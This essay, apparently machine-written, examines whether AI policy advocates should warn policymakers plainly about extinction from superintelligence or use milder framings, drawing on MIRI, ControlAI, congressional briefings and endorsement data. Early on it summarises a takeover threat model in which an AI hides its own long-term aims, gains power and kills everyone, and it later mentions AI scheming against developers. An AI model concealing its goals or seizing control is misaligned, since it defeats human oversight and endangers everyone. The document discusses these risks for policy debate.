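# Blunt extinction-risk messaging versus palatable framings in AI policy advocacy

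## What the two approaches say to policymakers

Some people who work on AI policy believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about whether to say so to policymakers. Those who use blunt messaging state the risk plainly and usually ask for something drastic, such as a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. Others, including many AI governance staff in Washington, use a palatable framing. They present AI policy as a response to concerns policymakers already have, such as cyberattacks, rivalry with China or harm to children, and give extinction little emphasis or leave it out.

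### The fear and the listener

The fear concerns superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne summarize it in *AI Safety*: a system with superhuman capacities could use them to pursue any goal, and some goals might require destroying humanity. That could happen if people misuse the system or if its goals differ from those its makers intended.

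A critic commenting on the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit and the best-known proponent of the extinction argument, reconstructed its case in four steps. Developers build an AI that acts as a single agent, with long-term aims of its own that it can hide. It improves itself, or gains power some other way, until it could take over the world at almost no risk to itself. Its aims have almost nothing to do with those its developers tried to instil, because training does not reliably produce the intended values. As a result, it kills everyone in pursuit of something humans would find meaningless. The critic found this argument weak, and said that a theory held so confidently should predict something about the years before the catastrophe. Another commenter replied that an endpoint can be easier to forecast than the path to it, just as the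 climate in 2100 is easier to forecast than the weather in two months. A third pointed out that climate models also make predictions for 2040 and 2070. The critic put the chance of extinction this century below 20%, and believed that several people at MIRI put it above 80% without a global pause.

Legislators come to this argument with little preparation. In *Import AI 410*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes that a senior policymaker must either hand AI to overloaded staff or find time for it in an overfull week. He says the experts then contradict one another: some call current AI hype, some call it important and want government to keep out, and some think it will probably kill everyone.

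Much of the learning falls to staffers, the aides who research issues and advise elected politicians. Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023) reports that 28 of them spent three days at a university workshop during the August recess. Some offices host scientists. For *The US Congress is taking on AI*, Jones (2024) interviewed Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist spending a year in Congress on a fellowship. Companies and think tanks also present their views to Congress. An IBM executive told participants at a Senate briefing that AI was not an existential risk and needed no licensing regime, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). In a statement to the Senate, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, likened fears of "God-like AI" to the earlier alarm over the Large Hadron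 Collider, a particle accelerator.

Advocates also ask for meetings. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue by the pseudonymous Orpheus and hath, describes the 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. Orpheus found that Congress had no settled views on AI and that many people wanted to learn. One reader of the dialogue was more skeptical, saying that many staffers get their jobs partly because they are good at pretending to listen. Senior policymakers may know even less. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay, estimates that at least a third of the policymakers its author has met in international forums have not reached the lowest level on its scale of political will.

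### The blunt approach

MIRI spent most of its history on technical research into making AI safe, but now prioritizes policy and communications. According to its *About Us* page, ControlAI is a non-profit active in Britain and the United States that drafts bills, briefs politicians, and focuses on the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

MIRI's communications strategy, published in May 2024, aims to convince major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. MIRI distrusts ordinary legislation because legislators trade concessions, which could weaken a law meant to keep humanity alive. It believes politicians will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that their own children would die without them. In the meantime, it makes the smaller request that governments and AI companies set up an "off-switch", meaning the international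 controls on computing power and the procedures they would need to halt dangerous development if they later chose to.

MIRI's first audience is policymakers and their staff. It also wants to reach the advisers they consult, especially those with national-security experience, and the general public, because elected politicians like to please constituents. It seeks technical readers partly to hold its own arguments to a high standard. MIRI does not expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and does not think it needs to, so a staffer who checks its claims with other experts will keep hearing disagreement.

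Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, stay inside the Overton window (the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme), and build credibility rather than risk it by sounding weird. MIRI declined. It replied that many other organisations already take a pragmatic approach, and that many of their employees agree with MIRI in private but give the public a "watered-down version", so somebody should be candid. It also argued that audiences are numb to political theatre and can tell when someone is manipulating them. MIRI thinks its most important reason is probably that its request is so large that only the full message could motivate it. It accepts that people may discount or disinvite it in the short term, and that as a newcomer to politics it is very likely making some mistakes.

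These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. If the only problem is that no one speaks bluntly, MIRI can do so while everyone else carries on as before. But if palatable framings cannot produce adequate laws at all, everyone else is wasting time. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, lean towards the harsher conclusion in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, they argue that remedies for deepfakes or AI-assisted bioterrorism differ from the remedy for superintelligence, and that there may not be time to lead politicians gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence. They still regard job loss and bioterrorism as real issues, and see some use in pointing out where the problems overlap.

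### The palatable approach

Few practitioners have described this approach in their own words. Most descriptions come from critics, and some of the fullest first-hand ones come from Anthropic, which would have to obey the rules under discussion. The approach has three main versions, which advocates often combine.

A national-security framing bases its case on weapons, cyberattacks, hostile states or competition with China. *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, by Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gives a reason to use this framing. Political interest in AI safety rises and falls, so one of its recommendations is to propose policies that reduce AI risk and also serve a goal the government already has. Government testing of advanced models is one example, because it helps a country understand and defend against outside threats.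 Another is preparing for AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, which is useful in the near term whatever one thinks of extinction risk and builds the capacity to notice early signs of something worse. The Federation of American Scientists uses similar vocabulary in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which describes its fellows' work under cybersecurity, biosecurity, national security and AI governance.

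A near-term-harm framing starts with harms that are already happening or expected soon, such as fraud, job loss and chatbots that harm children. Its clearest spokesman in Washington is Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In his March 2026 *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, he asked senators whether they would repeat with AI the mistakes of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields internet platforms from liability for what users post. In Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026), he connected near-term harms to the risk from AI whose goals have gone wrong. He said that algorithmic discrimination, dependence on chatbots and similar harms wear down democratic institutions and people's ability to think clearly, and that a society with weakened institutions will find it harder to deal with such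 AI. He also expects voters' worries about jobs and children to be what finally moves Congress.

Another reason is psychological. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) argues that people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle with information that has no personal reference point. The paper is about the public, though, and may apply less to staffers, whose job includes unpleasant meetings. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology founder, recommends that public campaigns open with concrete harms but calls ControlAI's extinction-risk messaging to parliamentarians critical work. The founder hopes that a law provoked by a visible harm will widen later. Britain's Online Safety Act grew partly out of anger at the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, and ministers have extended it several times since.

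Advocates who take the incremental approach ask policymakers for modest measures that can pass now, in the hope of building on them. In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes beginning with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, and building up the government's ability to use what it learns. A market for independent assessment of AI companies would follow, and then targeted rules for whatever faults the assessors find. He opposes a pause even for those who care only about catastrophe. He argues that a national pause without an enforceable treaty would push chips, money and talent abroad, and that politicians facing an election would take the national win and postpone the treaty.

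Uncertainty is the other reason to take small steps. In *GPT2, Five Years On*, Clark (2024) prefers pursuing a few ideas that look good in every future, such as government monitoring of AI capabilities, to betting on one confident model of the risk. He adds that powers given to a government are hard to take back and that drastic proposals create many opponents. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) likewise want to avoid overregulation now while building the government's capacity to act later.

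Advocates may also make small requests because policymakers would not accept larger ones at the time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei recalls that safety advocates, including his company Anthropic, concentrated on transparency laws, labour data and export controls on chips because these "felt like all that was possible". He now thinks the dangers are plain enough to justify mandatory testing and a government power to block a model's release. So at least one prominent incrementalist asked for more when the evidence changed, although he still considers anything stronger than these measures premature.

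### Four choices that the debate often merges

An advocate preparing for a meeting has to decide which danger to name, how likely to say it is, what to ask for and what tone to take. In practice, advocates mix bold and timid choices freely, though writers on both sides tend to treat the four decisions as one choice between bold and timid.

MIRI calls extinction the default outcome, yet its request for an off switch is milder than a request for a halt. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI risk, discusses extinction in national-security terms. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, he compares AI with biotechnology and nuclear weapons, and he asks for "common-sense safeguards" and controls built into chips. A drastic request can also be based on familiar worries. Leicht describes a coalition for slowing AI that includes people concerned mainly with jobs, the environment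 or the power of technology companies.

Some in Washington also raise existential risk directly. *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, advised Congress in 2023 to begin with existential risk, because it could attract support from both parties and deserved attention even if the risk was small. When five senators introduced a bill on extreme AI risks, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* quoted Carson, who leads with other dangers at other times, praising the bill for addressing "existential risks" by name.

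Every lobbyist practises selective emphasis, but it becomes concealment when an advocate lets the listener believe that their main worry is bioweapons when it is superintelligence. This depends on what the advocate believes, so one who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and talks about cyberattacks is hiding nothing. On the palatable side, Whittlestone insists that a proposal must "genuinely" serve its stated purpose and warns against false pretences. On the blunt side, *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* allows a great deal of simplification but calls it dishonest to propose rules because of extinction while presenting them as something else. The two positions are closer than the general debate suggests, and both would probably rule out giving a false answer when asked directly what worries one most.

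Nobody has measured how common such concealment is. MIRI says that many people at other organisations agree with it privately, but gives no names or numbers. Clark offered a hint in March 2025 when he promised that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright about our views on AI". The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted the promise on his blog, usually discounts such talk from AI companies but takes Clark more seriously than most (Willison, 2025).

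In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025), Soares urged people in AI policy to state their real beliefs "loudly and often". In the discussion below the post, he gave examples of statements he considers courageous. One is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death", and another is that humanity should not be racing towards superintelligence. He even considers it brave for the head of an AI company to say that all such companies should ideally shut down, but that he is building the technology anyway because he expects to do it better than others would. Soares adds that the speaker must mean it, and he finds the decision to build the technology perhaps a bit cowardly.

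Soares's examples of cowardly messaging sound milder. One is the remark that everyone can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. Another is the plea to take a danger seriously even if it is very unlikely, because the consequences would be so huge. Soares calls these cowardly when the speaker privately thinks the danger from superintelligence is pressing or substantial. The first remark would pass his test if the speaker's main fear were bioterrorism, because the test is whether the speaker has "straightforwardly named the key issue" as they see it.

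Advocates can be blunt in this sense and still be polite. In Soares's example, the advocate tells a senator that he doesn't have to agree, states the belief, offers to discuss the reasons and proposes working together where their interests overlap. Bluntness also doesn't require a high estimate of the risk. One commenter, who rejects the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, said that a person can state with equal conviction that the threat is real and that society is doing too little about it.

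Another commenter objected to Soares's advice to share such concerns as though they were obvious. Listeners who don't find a claim obvious may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and may feel unable to ask why anyone believes it. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what the listener believes, and said he didn't want anyone to pretend to be certain.

### One meeting, three openings

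In a hypothetical meeting, an advocate who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone has twenty minutes with a staffer for a senator on a committee that handles technology. The staffer also covers telecoms, shipping and consumer protection.

An advocate who begins with extinction tells a Senate staffer that companies are trying to build machines far more capable than people, that nobody knows how to control such machines, and that she expects everyone to die if the companies succeed. The staffer will want to know who else believes this and why another visitor called it science fiction. If she answers convincingly, the conversation moves to her proposal for an international halt. One senator cannot deliver that, so the advocate needs a first step ready, perhaps a hearing or a bill to prepare an off-switch for AI development.

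If an advocate begins with a foreign government stealing an American model and using it to attack power stations, a staffer needs no persuading that this would be bad. The staffer will want to know whether new rules would slow American companies down in competition with China. The advocate would naturally ask for export controls, better security at the companies and tests for dangerous cyber capabilities. The staffer could agree with all of this and still conclude that America should build superintelligence first.

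An advocate might instead begin with a constituent's child who has become attached to a chatbot. A senator's staffer would then ask how many families have complained and whether the state already has a law. A bill on age limits or company liability could go to the senator that week, but it would not stop a company from training a superintelligence.

An advocate could ask a legislative staffer for incident reporting whether she opens the meeting with extinction, security, or child safety, but the reports would cover different things. If she opens with extinction, the staffer might draft a bill that covers systems evading their developers' control. The bill might instead cover stolen models and cyberattacks if she opens with security, or injuries to children if she opens with child safety. In the last two meetings, she can still mention extinction if the staffer asks what else worries her,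 but the staffer may not ask.

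## Whether talk of extinction costs or earns credibility

The credibility argument for palatable framings holds that advocates have limited standing with policymakers, that extreme claims use it up, and that an advocate who has lost it cannot get even modest measures. If so, an advocate who opens with extinction may fail to get an incident-reporting rule as well as a halt to AI development.

Blunt advocates accept the first premise. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez says that as a policy adviser at a civil-society group, she lacks the authority to make a convincing case on her own that AI poses an extinction risk. She briefed the lawmakers, all British, for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025.

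The second premise has some direct support. In September 2026, after a departing Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon and several of his colleagues warned that AI could kill everyone, the senior Democrat on a congressional committee told Axios anonymously that anyone who arrives with such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). A politician speaking anonymously has little reason to pose, so the remark is probably sincere. But the same lawmaker agreed that Congress needed a better grasp of AI and supported a select committee on it, partly so that the lawmaker's staff would not have to spend time learning the subject. This support was lukewarm, but it counts against the third premise because the lawmaker backed a modest measure despite dismissing the warning.

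*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), a second Axios report, describes lawmakers and staffers in both parties who wished the heads of AI companies would stop talking about catastrophe and build their products safely. They complained that executives swing between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in one appearance. This is weaker evidence against blunt messaging than it first appears, because the complaints were about company heads, and some were about what they had failed to disclose. Officials were angry that Amodei had attended a meeting with President Trump in late September without disclosing safety incidents in which Anthropic's models affected government websites. "They were hiding the ball," one said. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

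Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei on 5 October. According to *Panic-inducing* (Stan, 2026), he asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction. He wanted Amodei to use a more palatable framing and emphasise national security instead. However, much of his objection was to a company issuing such warnings while preparing to sell shares, and that part would not apply to a non-profit. Other Republicans responded differently. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development", as *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports.

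Advocates may also lose credibility slowly if the danger they warn about doesn't appear soon. During the first wave of public warnings in 2023, some people who took extinction risk seriously worried that dangerous systems might still be decades away. In that case, by 2028 or so, voters would have seen useful products and some ordinary harms, and politicians who had spoken of extinction would look foolish. Advocates would then have to win them over again just as the danger became acute. Others replied that AI would keep improving, so the early warnings would not look silly. One skeptic countered that impressive products that seemed harmless might make people less worried.

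Something like the predicted embarrassment has happened. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, describes a frightening new model and experts calling for a moratorium, then reveals that he is talking about March 2023. Yet the warnings of September 2026 alarmed dozens of members of Congress, so some people were still willing to listen after the earlier ones. Advocates can lower the risk of embarrassment by not committing to a date. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which critics will be able to check in 2030. Soares and Yudkowsky are more careful in their online supplement. They mention company heads who expect AI to outdo human AI researchers within one to four years. They say they hope these forecasts are wrong, but that neither they nor policymakers know them to be wrong.

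### What listeners make of a milder reason

Soares and Yudkowsky think the palatable approach is what damages credibility. They argue that when an advocate presses an issue he considers secondary, the weaknesses that make it secondary for him will show in his argument, and even an unusually good liar will sound slightly "off". The listener concludes that the advocate is either confused or not being candid, and a poor ally either way.

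A mild request can look odd for a similar reason. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares discusses SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. Soares asks why anyone who expected everybody to die would propose annual reports, and says doing so would "practically be fishy". He notes that Ted Cruz and JD Vance described AI regulation as a hindrance in competing with China or a way for established companies to keep out rivals. A friend of his who helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views.

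By September 2026, Anthropic employees were saying outright that AI could kill all humans, but Cruz was still suspicious of the industry's motives. Raw Story's *I'm not buying it* (2026) quotes him on "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their dominance. This is only a partial test of whether blunt warnings earn credibility, because Cruz was reacting to people in the industry and might respond differently to MIRI.

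Other reactions fit Soares's account better. Senator Rick Scott told Raw Story that people with families should not be building something that will kill their families. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic think AI is moving too fast, they can slow themselves down. Both men checked the warning against what the companies were doing, as Soares describes, and found a mismatch. Such checking is harder on people who warn of extinction while building the technology than on people who merely ask for too little.

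Pairing a warning about extinction with a moderate request doesn't always arouse suspicion. ControlAI asked parliamentarians to back a campaign that acknowledged extinction risk and called for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems, which is much less than a worldwide halt. People had told the group that lawmakers would never support such strong wording, but García Martínez reports that one in three of those it met did. This shows that the combination can work, but not that blunt wording won more support than softer wording would have, because the lawmakers had already agreed to a briefing and nobody tried a milder text on a similar group. An advocate could also tell a staffer that she would like a halt but is asking for a reporting rule because that is what the legislature can pass this year.

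### The book endorsements

Soares gives numbers from the search for endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title is its thesis. He believes he and Yudkowsky approached only seven national-security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and the last said they had no time.

The five did not all endorse the same thing. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on national security, called the book a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly lead to "global human annihilation". Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said that the authors raise an incredibly serious issue that demands attention, which she could say without agreeing with them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction.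 He allowed that his doubt might be a failure of imagination, and thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

Soares discloses how the sample of endorsements was filtered. Cold emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies. Most people working in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some praised the book privately. Most people the authors reached through a slight personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, endorsed it. Soares recalls no failures in that group, but admits that the table of attempts soon "devolved into chaos". One participant in the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argued that the endorsements would be surprising even if the authors had picked only the best, since "you usually just can't find cherries like those".

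The endorsements count against the prediction that respectable people would shun the book, but they are weaker evidence about Congress. Former officials no longer face voters, and praising a book commits them to less than sponsoring a bill would. The palatable approach is designed for sitting politicians, most of whom would not be quoted. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of the Overton window, but remained unsure that the bill should have been bolder, and an approach that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

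Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest concern the other guests raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, including superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map". Skeptics have told Soares that such officials may only be saying what their supporters want to hear. If so, these guests had misjudged what was palatable, since the official was willing to voice a more extreme concern than they had.

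### Who delivers the warning

García Martínez prefers to raise extinction with parliamentarians by opening with the one-sentence statement from 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and then handing over the list of people who signed it. If she simply told them that AI poses an extinction risk, they would probably ask "How so?", and she would have to prove it without the standing to do so. She explains that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some parliamentarians notice Bill Gates on the list. If a parliamentarian seems surprised or uncomfortable, she says that she felt the same and asked herself what was driving the concern, which lets her move on to how companies develop AI.

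Soares also appeals to authority, but more combatively. When listeners are dismissive, he suggests asking them what they think they know that the Nobel laureates, the heads of the AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. García Martínez lets the parliamentarian reach that thought on their own, which is probably safer with someone whose help she needs.

The first premise of the credibility argument largely does not apply to her method, because advocates who use it no longer depend on their own standing. But the signatories endorsed only the statement, which gives no probability and does not call for a halt, so advocates who ask for a halt must argue for it themselves.

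The best names to cite also depend on the listener. Insiders impress some politicians. Mills (2026) writes in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that leading Democrats demanded new restrictions in November 2026 after Axios reported on safety alarms inside the leading companies. With a senator who distrusts those companies, an advocate might do better to cite Hinton and Bengio before the chief executives.

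### The suspicion of a sales pitch

Politicians and others have suspected the companies of several motives. Senator Ted Budd wondered whether they were creating demand for security products they would later sell. On the left, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are rapidly spending their investors' money. Experts and former government evaluators interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

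The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers three charges against frightening talk about AI: that it advertises a powerful product, distracts from present harms such as plagiarism and water use, and persuades governments to trust AI only to a few large companies. He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Hinton left Google to warn people and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. It is hard to see marketing in Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, a decision that could have cost him $2 million in equity.

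Alexander's second argument is that company leaders held these fears before they had companies. Amodei debated the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he did not work in technology, and in 2017 he worried publicly about an arms race between AI developers. Alexander adds that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb" as business strategy.

The first two arguments make it very hard to believe that the companies invented the fear. They are weaker against Serazio, who accepts that the risks may be real but says the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends it. He reasons that buyers will conclude that a system able to wipe out civilization can handle their emails. An executive who sincerely fears extinction can also still draft a law that favors his firm over its competitors, so a staffer should ask who would gain from the particular rule.

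Independent advocates inherit some of this suspicion. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks worried people struggle to convey how crazy the situation is much more because many of them work at AI companies than because they quarrel among themselves. When parliamentarians raise the hype theory, García Martínez, like Alexander, points to scientists and to employees who gave up equity. An advocate with no ties to the companies can add that her own group sells nothing.

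### Tone and confidence

Shlegeris was also the commenter who objected to presenting contested claims as obvious. He advises speakers to adapt to whether listeners already agree with a claim, disagree, are unsure, or have never considered it, and if they have never considered it, to whether they will accept it immediately. He tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the idea that AI might want to take people's things. A blogger once criticized Shlegeris himself for treating strange beliefs as obvious in a talk that he had hoped would invite argument.

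García Martínez's practice suggests that advocates can follow this advice without hiding anything. She avoids jargon and explains how AI systems work before she says that some of them may scheme against their developers. She takes this approach from Yudkowsky, who wrote that an argument must start from what the audience already knows or accepts.

Matthew Barnett, the AI researcher who wanted MIRI's theory to make predictions about the years before the catastrophe, objected that MIRI is more confident than its evidence justifies. This objection is harder to answer by changing how MIRI delivers its message. The survey Alexander cites cannot settle the matter in MIRI's favor, because a researcher who gives a 10% chance of disaster has good reason to be alarmed but still thinks disaster will probably not happen.

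Overstatement is also easy for a staffer to catch. Soares wrote in the forum discussion that hardly anyone who has studied the issue thinks the danger is "really small". One commenter cited Quintin Pope, a well-known skeptic who had put the chance of doom at around 1%. Another said they had met educated skeptics at or below that level. Soares pointed out that he had allowed for exceptions, but a staffer who had just spoken to one of these skeptics might still trust the rest of the briefing less.

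### What an honest doubter should say

An advocate who thinks extinction is possible but unlikely has to decide what her estimate means before she can report it honestly. Suppose she puts the chance at 10%. She may think that superintelligence would kill everyone one time in ten. Or she may think the chance is 50% if governments do nothing, but be 80% confident that they will act in time and remove the danger, which also gives 10% (0.2 × 0.5). Soares argues that someone whose optimism depends on humanity changing course must say plainly that humanity is now heading for disaster. He is right about the second case, because the staffer she is talking to may be one of the people she is counting on to act, and he may leave the problem to others if she tells him only "10%".

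An advocate who thinks the danger is small can say so, but she should be careful about arguing that even a tiny chance deserves attention because the stakes are so high. One forum commenter warned that people hear this argument constantly and have learned to ignore it. The advocate will probably do better to explain how the disaster could happen and which precautions are worth taking anyway, much as Shanahan did in his endorsement.

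An advocate's estimate of the risk also affects what she can honestly ask for. One commenter, arguing from a risk of about 25%, said he would not tell people that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop" without saying how, because a badly managed stop could make matters worse. He compared such a demand to that of the Iranian leftists who confidently called for an end to the Shah's regime. Another participant replied that people with these reservations often tell outsiders only that stopping is naive, and don't mention that they would want to stop if it could be done well. The first commenter admitted he had sometimes made this mistake and said he now tries to mention both.

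An advocate who gives a moderate estimate may still be accused of alarmism. In his letter, Senator Moreno cited an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's estimate makes a bad outcome much less likely than not, but Moreno still called Amodei's commentary "panic-inducing".

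## Whether blunt talk changes what policymakers will consider

A senator can call a warning "panic-inducing" and still come to think Congress must deal with its subject. Blunt messaging might therefore hurt an advocate's standing somewhat and still widen the Overton window, which MIRI hopes to "shatter". It could widen the window by informing politicians, by showing those who already worry that others share their concern, or by changing how politicians see other advocates' proposals.

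### How speech could move the window

Many politicians have never heard the case for extinction risk, so they cannot consider a policy that depends on it. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the British parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous. An advocate who talks only about fraud or cyberattacks gives that parliamentarian no reason to question this assumption.

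Other politicians may already worry but keep quiet because they expect colleagues to find the worry silly. They lack common knowledge, a state in which people know something, know that others know it, and so on. Suppose four senators privately fear superintelligence. The first will speak regardless, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third wants two colleagues to go first, and the fourth wants three. The first senator's speech then leads the other three to speak in turn. But if the second senator also wants two colleagues to go first, only the first speaks, although all four are just as worried.

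ControlAI relies heavily on this idea. In the discussion under a progress report by its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), the group says it aims to make sure people know that other people know about the risk. To the same end, García Martínez keeps her pitch short and memorable, because a parliamentarian who cannot repeat an argument will be reluctant to speak about it in public.

Some politicians seem to worry in private. The official at Soares's dinner feared superintelligence more than the other guests dared to mention. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), describes a congressional roundtable in April at which each member shared worries about AI. The headline mentions fears of "destruction", but one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and another about AI-generated pornography. Politicians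 can learn at such a meeting that their colleagues are uneasy about AI without learning that any of them fears extinction.

Blunt advocates could also affect policymakers who never accept their argument. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's radicals do to its moderates. A staffer who has just heard a request for a worldwide halt may find an incident-reporting rule modest by comparison, or may dismiss everyone who talks about AI safety as a crank and avoid the moderates too.

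Research on other movements gives some support to the idea that radical groups help moderate ones. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines found that moderate American civil rights organisations received more money from outside donors as Black militancy grew. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants. The presence of a radical group made the moderate group seem less radical and increased participants' support for it. A later study of Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked a motorway in 2022, linked awareness of the group to greater support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth.

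However, the effect in the experiments came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, not radical demands. MIRI and ControlAI make radical demands by conventional means such as books and briefings, so these results give little reason to expect the two groups to help moderates much. The studies also measured the reactions of donors and the public, who have less reason than politicians to worry about whom they are seen with.

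### Wasil's meetings in Congress

Akash Wasil, who appears as Orpheus in the 2023 dialogue, visited Washington while working for the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the one-sentence statement on extinction. He first consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance. Most thought talking to Congress was important but were unsure about it, and one prominent figure told him not to go. Some feared that politically clumsy newcomers would damage existing efforts, a harmful flank effect.

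In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Wasil says he found staffers open-minded, though he had expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Some said they were already worried about AI like Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Often they seemed sincerely concerned about extinction but had no plans to work on it and were glad that somebody else was. About a tenth of the offices were considering introducing a bill or taking a leading part in someone else's.

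Wasil counted about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill, or one for every 13 to 18 meetings. He thinks most of the trip's value probably came from finding them.

These meetings are a poor test of blunt messaging, because Wasil was not especially blunt. He introduced his subject as "global security risks from advanced AI" and listed loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, among other dangers. He says he didn't hide it, but would probably emphasise it more if he did the trip again. His experience does suggest that mentioning extinction rarely ended a conversation in mid-2023. We can only guess whether more emphasis would have won him more allies or fewer. He thinks some people in Washington would lose influence if they were completely direct.

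He came away thinking the Overton window was "extremely wide" because Congress had not yet formed fixed opinions on AI. He also learned that Congress rarely passes anything. Bills can die at many stages for dull reasons, so an idea that politicians find quite acceptable may still never become law.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has held many more meetings and asks politicians for something it can count. García Martínez had briefed about 70 politicians by mid-May 2025. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

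Miotti reports that by January 2026 about half of the British lawmakers ControlAI briefed had gone on to support it, up from the third that García Martínez reported. In their 2026 assessment of the campaign, lgonza (a pseudonymous member of the group Torchbearer Community) and a co-author put the rate at 48.5%. They count 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 of them in Westminster, after more than 160 meetings.

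| Country and date | Briefed | Supporters | Success rate given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, May 2025 | 70+ politicians | – | About 1 in 3 | García Martínez |
| UK, January 2026 | – | 110+ | About 1 in 2 | Miotti |
| UK, May 2026 | 160+ meetings | 125 | 48.5% | lgonza |
| Canada, undated | 120+ MPs and senators | 30+ | None | ControlAI |
| US, undated | 100+ members of Congress and staff | – | None | ControlAI |

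The British rates are compatible, but they imply that politicians signed much more often after the later meetings. lgonza's 48.5% excludes politicians who supported the campaign before a meeting and those who signed without one. If each of the 160 meetings was with one politician who had not yet signed, that rate gives about 78 supporters, and the other 47 or so signed some other way. About 23 of the first 70 signed, so on the same assumption around 54 of the next 90 did, or 60%.

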